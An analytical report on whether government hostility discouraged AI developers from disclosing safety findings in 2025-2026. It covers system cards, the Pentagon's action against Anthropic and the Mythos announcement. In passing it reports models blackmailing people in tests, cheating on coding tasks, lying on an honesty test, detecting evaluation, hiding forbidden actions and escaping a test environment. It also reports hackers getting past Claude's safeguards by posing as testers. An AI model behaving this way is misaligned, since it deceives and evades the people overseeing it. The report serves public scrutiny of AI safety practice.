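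The exemption is a good answer to the charge that this particular bill would crush small companies, but a weaker answer to Sacks's wider complaint, because other states could copy the law without the exemption. Amodei's choice of what to defend matters more for disclosure. Like Sacks, he treated the quarrel as one about regulation and political bias. He promised that the company would keep being honest and straightforward, but he did not mention the blackmail test or any other alarming result, and he cited the company's system cards only as evidence that its models were becoming politically neutral.

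The attack had also done the company little material harm so far. Sacks publicly disputed a report that his criticism had led to federal scrutiny of Anthropic, and noted that the White House had recently approved the company's app for government use. In the earlier calculation, r was probably small in 2025, consisting mostly of bad publicity and worry about what might come next. The company's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 was much more serious.

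### What Anthropic published afterwards

Anthropic's later documents did not, on the whole, become shorter or vaguer. They should have, especially about misalignment, if public anger or Sacks's accusation had discouraged the company. Within a month it returned to the blackmail result in the June study, which covered 16 models, including some from competitors. That summer it publicly corrected the May card, replacing wrong figures for a test of whether models cheat on impossible programming tasks. A year after the original finding, it published an explanation of why Claude had blackmailed people in the experiment and said it had fixed the problem (Fortune, 2026).

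The system cards support the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4.1, a modest update, received only a short addendum in August 2025, but the September card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about 150 pages. It included a long alignment assessment, and both the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research tested the model. That card appeared two weeks before Sacks's post, so it is evidence only about the effect of the public backlash in May. The first card for a large new model after his post, for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, was about as long and kept the alignment assessment and the institute's testing. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, had more than 200 pages.

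Outside testing did become less informative in one respect. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the model remarked so often that it was probably being tested that Apollo doubted the results would show much. Anthropic disclosed this, but a reader who only counted outside evaluations might mistake the missing assessment for growing secrecy.

In November Anthropic also reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into the computer systems of about 30 targets. The group succeeded against a few of them, and Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The report reflected poorly on Anthropic, since the hackers had got past Claude's safeguards partly by claiming to be legitimate security testers. In response, the House Committee on Homeland Security asked Amodei to testify, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat,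 called for urgent regulation. On 2 December, Anthropic's head of national security submitted testimony to a Senate subcommittee, published as Chhabra (2025), *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*.

Publishing this report was an easier decision than publishing the blackmail test. The report identified a foreign adversary that the administration was already worried about, and it supported the company's argument for keeping advanced chips out of China. The victims or their governments might have revealed the attacks anyway. Its publication shows that Sacks had not frightened Anthropic out of disclosing risks altogether, but it is weak evidence about whether the company would disclose findings that embarrass it and that nobody in Washington would welcome.

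After October, the company changed most clearly in how it dealt with officials. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reported that Amodei met administration officials and senators of both parties in early December. His next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), was also more guarded than Clark's. It criticised earlier advocates of AI safety for sensational language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and asked for a sober discussion based on facts. Amodei still warned that the world was considerably closer to real danger than it had been in 2023. Official hostility may have contributed to the change of tone, but Amodei and Clark have always written differently, and publishing an essay of this kind is different from disclosing test results. The more guarded tone did not persuade Sacks. In August 2026, after he had left office,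 Fortune (2026) reported that he had repeated the charge of regulatory capture on his podcast.

The cards could have grown in large part because the models became more capable. A company that had campaigned for compulsory transparency would also have found it hard to disclose less while California's law was approaching.

### Whether Anthropic can stand for its rivals

Anthropic is an imperfect test case. It attracted more official hostility in 2025 than any other developer, but it is also the developer least likely to give way. It recruits researchers and wins customers partly on its reputation for candour, so the credit it gets for publishing (b) is unusually large. The harm from being caught withholding something (p) is also unusually large, because the press would treat a missing alignment section from Anthropic as news. Axios made a related point that Anthropic's lobbying might help it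 hire researchers who put safety first but would not help it in Trump's Washington. Anthropic can therefore keep disclosing risks after an accusation that would deter a company with less to gain from openness.

Anthropic's political position was also unusual. Amodei had publicly supported Kamala Harris for president, and the company was the only major laboratory to back SB 53. By the autumn it may have concluded that quieter system cards would not win it any goodwill. If so, withholding findings would have lost it credit without reducing the hostility. A rival on good terms with the White House had more to lose from disclosure. But it could also see that the accusation followed an essay and a lobbying campaign, and decide to avoid essays and lobbying while continuing to publish its test results.

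Anthropic's record is therefore good evidence against a strong version of the chilling claim, in which hostile words from an official are enough to make any developer publish less. It is much weaker evidence about companies that see a system card mainly as a chore. Those companies would need only a little pressure to write a less detailed one, and in the spring of 2025 some of them were already publishing late without any pressure from Sacks.

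## Late, missing and thinner system cards in 2025

Between March and July 2025, three of Anthropic's competitors released major models without a system card. Google published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks late, xAI published one for Grok 4 about six weeks late, and OpenAI declined to publish one for GPT-4.1. Sacks did not accuse Anthropic of fear-mongering until October, so his accusation cannot explain the late and missing cards.

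### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival models on common benchmarks. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, told them on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that model cards were "forthcoming". A week later, it still had not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

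Google said it had not published a card because the release was "experimental". According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, a senior director at Google, told a reporter on 3 April that the company used limited releases of this kind to collect feedback, and would publish a card when the model went into production. But days earlier Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. By contrast, OpenAI had published the *GPT-4.5 System Card* even though it called that model a "research preview".

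The first card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The longest table in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) compared the model's benchmark scores with those of competitors. On safety, Google gave five automated scores, most of which measured how often the model broke the company's content rules. It mentioned evaluations under its Frontier Safety Framework but gave no results from them, so readers could not tell from the card whether the model could help a hacker. Google listed the model's main safety limitations as refusing too many requests and sounding "preachy".

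Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called this documentation "meager". He guessed that results were missing either because Google had not finished its tests or because it now withheld results until a model's full release (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google later wrote that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. Google may therefore have released 2.5 based on that forecast and finished some of the tests afterwards.

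On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google expanded the card to 17 pages and included the results of specific tests. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, as updated on 9 May, reports that the model had reached an alert threshold for assistance with cyberattacks. Google sets these thresholds well below the level it considers dangerous, to give itself early warning. On a new set of hacking challenges, the version released in March solved 6 of 8 easy ones, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google promised to test more often and to speed up its safeguards. This was probably its most important finding about the model's risks, and it published the finding more than a month after people began using the model.

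The expanded card mentioned outside testers without naming them. In August, Google told TIME that they included Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and the UK AI Security Institute, which had received the model only after its release.

### GPT-4.1

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card on 14 April, two days before Google's first card appeared. A spokesperson explained that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch report excerpted by the news aggregator AllSides (2025). OpenAI argued, according to Kahn and Nolan, that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

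Benchmark results support the view that GPT-4.1 was behind the frontier. In Google's updated card, OpenAI's o3 answered 83% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, and GPT-4.1 answered 66%. On a set of software problems, o3 solved 69% and GPT-4.1 solved 55%. OpenAI probably did not break the 2023 White House commitments, since these did not cover models behind the frontier.

OpenAI's reason for not publishing a GPT-4.1 system card, that the model was not at the frontier, is weaker as an argument about risk. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model whose safety tests had found some risks below the company's threshold for withholding a release. Without a card, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold. A company that releases several models at a time can also use this argument to skip cards for all but the strongest.

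Two days later, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini along with the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. According to the card, an internal advisory group reviewed tests of biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and judged that neither model reached the "High" level in any of the three areas. The same week, OpenAI revised its policy on which risks it would assess before a release, dropping persuasion, a model's ability to manipulate people. Kahn and Nolan found experts divided over the revised policy, which some praised for its clarity.

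OpenAI did publish more in other forms. According to Briefly's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, a summary of press coverage, OpenAI opened a web page for safety results when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, and promised to update the page more often. The *GPT-5 System Card* lists GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest GPT-4.1 model, as the predecessor of one of the new models, so that line of models got a system card one generation late.

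### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on the night of 9 July, by Willison's account, also without a card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote that the company did not answer questions about whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said on X that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI had not joined the White House commitments, though it had signed the ones made in Seoul. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic and so hardly a neutral party, called the omission "reckless". He pointed out that users were already discovering odd behaviour for themselves, such as Grok looking up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI acknowledged this, changed the model's instructions and published the changes.

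xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, six weeks after the release. TIME was still reporting on 29 August that xAI had released no safety report, so either xAI published the card later than its date suggests or TIME missed it.

The findings were more alarming than Google's. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the business version of Grok 4 scored 60% and the consumer version 71%, compared with about 22% for human experts. xAI said the model's biological knowledge was the area that concerned it most, and that it had installed filters against requests related to biological weapons. Grok 4 also lied in 43% of cases on MASK, a test in which researchers question a model in a situation where lying would benefit it, then ask separately what it believes and compare the answers.

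That result met xAI's own standard, which allows a model to lie in up to half of cases. AI Lab Watch, a project that grades developers' safety practices, objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The LessWrong version of the post adds that xAI did not state whether it had met its other limit, answering fewer than one in 20 forbidden requests. The card reports that Grok answered almost no harmful questions but went along with 14% of harmful multi-step tasks, so whether it met that limit depends on which requests count.

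The same post notes that xAI apparently added instructions against misuse to Grok's system prompt in late August. According to the card, such instructions greatly reduced how many harmful requests Grok answered. The low figures may therefore come from a safer product than the one people used in July. A late card can mislead in this way even if every number in it is correct, because the developer has had time to fix problems that a card published on time would have exposed.

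### The official response and the cost of withholding

The clearest official response came from Britain, from legislators rather than ministers. On 29 August, 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the division's chief executive, now has 63 signatories, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI UK is a campaign group, and its volunteers had emailed their MPs to ask them to sign. The letter asked Google to:

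- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- publish a timetable for future safety reports
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and say when they did so

The complaint about unnamed testers was justified. The letter was less fair about the test results, since it did not mention that Google had published detailed results in April and a longer report in June. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It also confirmed to TIME that the AI Security Institute had tested the model, after previously leaving that question unanswered, so the letter and the press attention around it probably led Google to disclose at least one fact.

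The signatories had no power to penalise Google, and the British government had become less inclined to do so. During the 2024 election campaign, Peter Kyle, later the technology secretary, said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, according to TIME. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach.

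Fortune's and TIME's reports on these releases include no comment from any US federal official. Officials may have asked questions privately. But Google had apparently broken a promise to the White House, so an administration that valued the promise could easily have objected. This was indifference to a missing disclosure, whereas the worry about chilling effects usually concerns indifference to a published finding. It probably matters at least as much, because companies learn from it that they can stop disclosing.

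The three companies suffered little visible harm from withholding. Google received bad press, the letter and a protest outside its London office, where activists staged a mock trial, according to Briefly's *Protesters accuse Google of breaking its promises on AI safety*. OpenAI drew some critical coverage. A competitor's researcher criticised xAI, and Willison warned that the company would have to do much better if it wanted developers to build on Grok, though he was mainly complaining about antisemitic posts by an earlier version. None of these accounts mentions a fine, a lost contract or a customer who left. So p in the earlier calculation, the harm a developer suffers when others notice it withholding something, was small for these companies.

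Companies were also penalized unevenly. xAI had disclosed less than Google but received no such letter. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

### Measuring the detail in a card

Page counts are unreliable. Fortune reported that Google's first card was six pages long and TIME reported eight, while Google had numbered seven. More seriously, length is a poor guide to content. The Grok 4 card is about as long as Google's first one but contains far more about dangerous capabilities. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) has 28 pages, but 14 of them cover skills such as coding, office work and search.

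It is more informative to check whether a card lists the tests, their results, and any outsiders who ran them.

| Card | Numbered pages | Named tests of dangerous capabilities | Results | Outside safety testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16 April 2025 | 7 | None | None | Not mentioned |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9 May 2025 | 17 | RE-Bench, LAB-Bench, Hack the Box and others | Yes, with a verdict for each danger level | Mentioned but not named |
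| xAI, Grok 4, 20 August 2025 | 7, plus references | Virology Capabilities Test, WMDP, CyBench and others | Yes | Mentioned but not named |
| xAI, Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 28 | Virology Capabilities Test, WMDP, CyberGym and others | Yes | None named |

A checklist like this still doesn't measure the quality of the tests. Brundage and colleagues add that outsiders need, and rarely get, the precise conditions of each test and evidence that its result holds more generally. Precise numbers at least allow readers to catch mistakes. In its May card, Google gave Gemini an average score of 0.73 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which 1 represents a good human solution. Further down, the card still put the model at roughly 10 to 30% of expert performance. Google had recalculated the first figure and apparently forgot to update the second. The April card gave no score, so readers could not have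 spotted such a discrepancy there.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can run. All but two had a model card, and three quarters of the cards had safety-specific fields. Many of those fields contained only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no test procedure or observed failure. How much a card covered was predicted by who developed the model but not by how popular the model was, which suggests that users of these models do not reward thorough documentation. However, few of them are frontier models, and the researchers measured coverage by counting keywords, so a vague warning would count as much as a test result.

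The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, is the best-known attempt to score the companies themselves. It gives each developer one point, up to 100, for each item it discloses about how it builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of this fall reflects changes in the index. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators on data acquisition, usage and monitoring, and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI, which received 14. If ten companies kept a score of 58 and three newcomers scored 14, the average would drop to 48 without any company becoming more secretive.

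The index also measures much that has little to do with dangerous findings. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the 2025 edition, cites the card for o3 and o4-mini in giving OpenAI no point for disclosing how it acquires training data, because the company had named only broad categories such as public internet text and material from partners. An index based on a company's main model can also fail to reflect a missing card for another model, such as GPT-4.1. The fall in the average is therefore poor evidence of growing reluctance to disclose risks, though it is consistent with it.

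### Practice up to 2026

All three companies later published safety results more regularly, partly because laws began to require some of this in 2026. According to its *Frontier safety* page, Google now issues separate safety reports, such as the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, and summarises them in its model cards. The parliamentarians' letter probably did not prompt this change, because Google had already promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities in the April 2025 card. Google has also continued to publish unwelcome results. The later Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a service that tracks company documents.

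OpenAI added tests in some areas after removing persuasion from its list. The *GPT-5.1 System Card*, an addendum to the GPT-5 card, describes new routine tests of how its models respond to users who show signs of psychosis or mania, and of whether the models encourage emotional dependence. OpenAI was still publishing unflattering results in 2026, including its findings about monitoring GPT-6 Astra.

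xAI changed most. After Grok 4 it published cards for smaller updates as well, beginning with the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) came out on 17 November, five weeks after Sacks's accusation, and xAI described the testing as largely similar to Grok 4's. In the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, it still presented the document as an assessment of the model's safety.

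Three months later, xAI wrote that the primary purpose of the Grok 4.5 card was to detail the model's capabilities. The wording about biology also became milder. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the virology test, between the two scores for Grok 4, although xAI had given Grok 4 only the questions without images. In 2025 xAI had compared the results with those of human experts and called them its greatest concern, but in 2026 it left out the comparison and described the model's knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold". The rate of lying on the honesty test fell from 43% to 0.67%, but xAI had stopped counting answers in which the model was obviously playing a role, so the figures do not show how much more honest the model became. Anyone who measured xAI's disclosure by counting cards or pages would see steady progress and miss these changes.

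### Timing and rival explanations

The October accusation came too late to matter, but the change in American policy in early 2025 came early enough. Nolan and Kahn mentioned it and growing rivalry between the companies as possible reasons for the retreat from earlier commitments. The policy change could have contributed without frightening anyone, because Google had made its promise to an administration that no longer existed and could reasonably expect the new one not to ask about it. In the earlier calculation, this lowers p and g, the value of a useful official response, but leaves r, the expected harm from hostility, unchanged.

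Washington's attitude does not easily explain OpenAI's behaviour in April. OpenAI withheld a system card for one model on a Monday and published one for two others that Wednesday. Washington's attitude was the same on both days, but the models differed in how close they were to the frontier. A change in policy might still have made OpenAI more willing to use the exemption, but the exemption dated from 2023. Anthropic, under the same government, published about 120 pages on Claude Opus 4 in May.

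xAI fits the policy explanation even less well. According to Nolan, it had released earlier versions of Grok without published safety tests too, so it had no practice of disclosure to abandon. It then began publishing cards in August, with no visible change in the administration's attitude. The Grok 4 card mentions customers in the European Union, which suggests that European rules may have had something to do with it.

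Haste explains more of the record. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure on companies to be first had grown, and Google announced that it wanted to get the model to more people "asap". But Google's first card kept the comparison with competitors and left out the results on dangerous capabilities, whereas haste alone would suggest more even cuts. A company avoiding bad news might choose to omit those results, but unfinished tests would leave the same gap. Google also published the awkward cyber result soon afterwards, although nothing suggests that American officials had become more welcoming, so fear of their reaction is unlikely to have caused the delay.

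Release speed and loopholes in the voluntary commitments therefore explain most of the late, missing and thinner system cards. The change in policy is most plausible as a contributing cause at Google, which had made the clearest promise and had the most to lose if the government enforced it. Even there, the effects of policy and haste are hard to separate, because the administration was urging American companies to move faster.

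## The Pentagon's action against Anthropic and the claim of retaliation, 2026

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. The dispute began over what the military could use Claude for, not over a risk finding, but it matters for disclosure because a federal judge ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI safety.

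### The restrictions Anthropic would not drop

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

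Anthropic's reasons for the proposed limits were partly moral and partly technical. Amodei wrote to Under Secretary Emil Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. No system card or test result set off the dispute, but Anthropic was telling a customer what its product could not do.

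Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it.

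Hegseth's remark about other vendors may affect disclosure more than the insults do. A developer that hopes to sell a model for all lawful uses has a reason not to document that the model is unfit for one of them.

### Two designations and two lawsuits

The department relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the second case, Anthropic objected to the use of a law against sabotage to punish it for what it had said. The company wrote that it was not trying to force the department to do business with it.

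| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on national security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 law on procurement security |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin blocks the government's actions | 8 April: judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |
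| Retaliation claim | Accepted | Rejected |

### The legal test for retaliation

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for protected speech. In Lin's court, a company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected activity, that the government's action would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing that activity, and that the activity was a substantial motive for the action. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not merely that it could have.

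Courts test for a chilling effect by considering whether the government's actions would deter a hypothetical speaker of "ordinary firmness." A company that keeps talking can therefore win a retaliation claim, and its win does not establish that anyone disclosed less. In this case the government did not dispute that its actions would deter such a speaker, so the court did not have to weigh competing evidence on the point.

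Anthropic had evidence of serious harm. According to Lin's August order, more than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. A partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

### What Lin treated as protected speech

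For the March injunction, Lin had to decide only whether Anthropic was likely to win. Her ruling, reposted as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The injunction restored the situation as it was before 27 February but left the department free to choose another supplier. In August she granted summary judgment, which a court can do when the important facts are undisputed.

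Lin ruled that Amodei's statements in the dispute over safety restrictions were protected speech, including what he told Hegseth in person and his public statement afterwards. She also described his January essay, which called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a February interview with the New York Times. The government argued that speech connected with a contract negotiation was not protected. Lin answered that Anthropic was discussing the proper limits on the government's use of frontier AI, which is a matter of public concern. She held that the company's red lines, and its "practical and moral reasons" for them, were protected whether it stated them publicly or privately.

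The practical reasons were claims about what Claude could not safely do, so her reasoning would probably also protect a developer that published test results showing the same thing, although she did not have to decide that.

Lin relied heavily on the government's own words in assessing its motive. The department's entire written justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic had become a greater risk partly because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until the dispute became public, though the restrictions had been in place for two years. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreement.

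Michael also held it against Anthropic that one of its executives had privately questioned, to a software vendor, the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to that use. Raising a concern privately is therefore not necessarily safer than publishing it.

### The government's case

The government said it had acted because of Anthropic's refusal, not its speech, and would have assessed the same risk if the company had refused in silence. It argued that a supplier that insisted on limits and questioned operations might secretly alter a future model, and that such changes would be hard to detect. It also cited a 2025 incident in which a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

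By the summer the government had largely abandoned its main technical claim, that Anthropic could disable or change Claude during an operation. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining justification was that the department had lost trust in the company. Lin ruled that this loss of trust could not justify a ban covering agencies with no national security role or contractors' non-military dealings with Anthropic.

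The government's account of its motive is more convincing than its account of the technology. On 24 February Hegseth threatened the designation if Anthropic refused the terms, not if it spoke to the press. Anthropic then refused and issued its public statement on the same day, so the timing of the punishment does not show which act prompted it. Lin replied that the threat itself followed weeks of press coverage. Michael's memorandum is good evidence that publicity contributed to the designation, but it is less clear that Anthropic would have avoided it by refusing silently. If the refusal alone was enough, other developers would learn to accept the military's terms rather than to stop talking about risk.

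In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. They did not decide the retaliation claim at that stage, but they described the cause of the designation much as the government did. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes them as calling Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the designation.

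On 25 September the court upheld the designation, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog report, quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk. The majority also held that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit. The decision lets the department exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but does not revive the wider bans that Lin struck down.

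On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

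### The warning from OpenAI and Google employees

More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic on the day it sued (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*). Lin counted 38 signatories and quoted their warning that the government's actions would chill "professional debate on the benefits and risks of frontier AI systems". The signatories argued that the people best placed to understand the technology, including its potential for catastrophic misuse, would become less willing to discuss it.

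The signatories worked for companies that could gain from Anthropic's exclusion, which makes the brief more credible. But the brief makes a prediction about debate among experts, and the passages Lin quoted contain no example of a company withholding a finding. The employees also signed their names, so they at least had not been silenced.

Anthropic's April brief lists its supporters in the D.C. Circuit, among them former judges, retired officers, Catholic theologians and several technology trade associations. No other frontier developer appears in its own name. The other developers may have feared the administration, or they may have seen no reason to help a competitor.

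### Anthropic's risk statements as evidence against it

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, filed a brief supporting the government in April. In O'Neill (2026), *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, the institute summarised its argument that companies that sell vital technology to the military should not dictate how it fights. The summary does not mention Anthropic's warnings about AI.

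A blog post by astral100, an AI agent built on Claude, gives a fuller and more troubling account. It reports that the brief quoted several of Anthropic's disclosures as evidence that its products were dangerous enough to justify the designation:

- a passage in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card about the model's occasional discomfort with being a product
- a figure in the same card of 15 to 20% for the probability that the model is conscious
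- Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI destroys humanity
- the escape of a later model, Mythos, from its test environment

This is a second-hand account by an interested party, though astral100 disclosed its connection to Anthropic and said the quotations were accurate. If the account is right, the institute treated candour about risk as an admission. The institute's argument may not have affected the result, since the majority took the department's reasons largely from Michael's memorandum.

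There is firmer evidence that the government used Amodei's public statements. According to Lin's August order, the official record compiled to justify the designation included Amodei's January essay on the risks of AI, which takes up 88 pages. Michael's memorandum also cited Amodei's public statements as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but it used them to show hostility towards the department, not to show that Claude was dangerous.

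The use that astral100 describes would be the greater deterrent to publishing findings, because a developer can publish a detailed system card without criticising officials, but any alarming result in it gives opponents something to quote. Astral100 suggested that before publishing a risk assessment, companies ask how a hostile litigator would read it, and stressed that the aim should not be to suppress anything. Lawyers who reviewed a card this way would probably still soften its wording.

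### Whether a retaliation ruling restores the incentive to speak

A court can reduce r, the expected loss from official hostility. In the earlier example, the developer had a one-in-ten chance of losing a contract worth 50, so r was 5. If a court would certainly reverse most of the damage and leave a loss of 10, r falls to 1. If the developer thinks it has only an even chance of winning, r is 3. Publishing was worth 4 to a developer that expected no help from officials, so it would withhold the finding if the courts offered no protection, but publish if it thought it had an even chance of winning.

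Anthropic's experience suggests that the protection is only partial. The company obtained an injunction within four weeks, but a final ruling from Lin took six months, and a smaller company might not have been able to afford two lawsuits. The September decision made the outcome of similar cases harder to predict. Lawyers at Blank Rome responded by suggesting that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Customers who leave out of caution may not return even if a court rules for the company. The government also has other powers, such as the export controls it used against two Claude models in June.

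Anthropic kept disclosing risks. Only weeks after the designation, it briefed senior officials at several agencies about Mythos before giving anyone outside the company access. But when it announced the model, it already had Lin's injunction, and the government wanted to use Mythos. Anthropic's conduct is therefore weak evidence of what a developer without those advantages would do.

The next developer could find it harder to prove a retaliatory motive. Trump and Hegseth announced their reasons on social media, and Michael put his in a memorandum. Lin contrasted this with another 2026 case, in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, upheld an executive order that contained no retaliatory language. Hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points had not been enough to show retaliation. An official who quietly declines to renew a contract would leave even less evidence.

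## The Mythos warnings and the export order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department responded to a danger by barring foreigners from using Anthropic's two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for everyone. Anthropic had been warning about models of this class for two months, so some critics concluded that it had brought the order on itself. If other developers believe that, officials could discourage disclosure as much by acting on warnings as by dismissing them.

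### What Anthropic disclosed in April

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it would not make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine. It did nearly all of this without human guidance.

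The same skill helps attackers and defenders, so Anthropic gave the model only to organisations that could use it to repair important software. Eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple and Microsoft, joined at launch, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic wanted them to make progress on repairs before comparable models became common.

For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the flaw's details. Nobody can work back from the hash to the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company already had them in April. Developers can use this method to let others verify a dangerous finding later without helping attackers now.

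Anthropic also published a system card of about 245 pages, its first for a model not on general sale. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but reported rare cases in which its models took clearly forbidden actions and, more rarely still, seemed to hide them. It admitted discovering mistakes late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. It judged the risk from misalignment to be very low, but higher than for earlier models.

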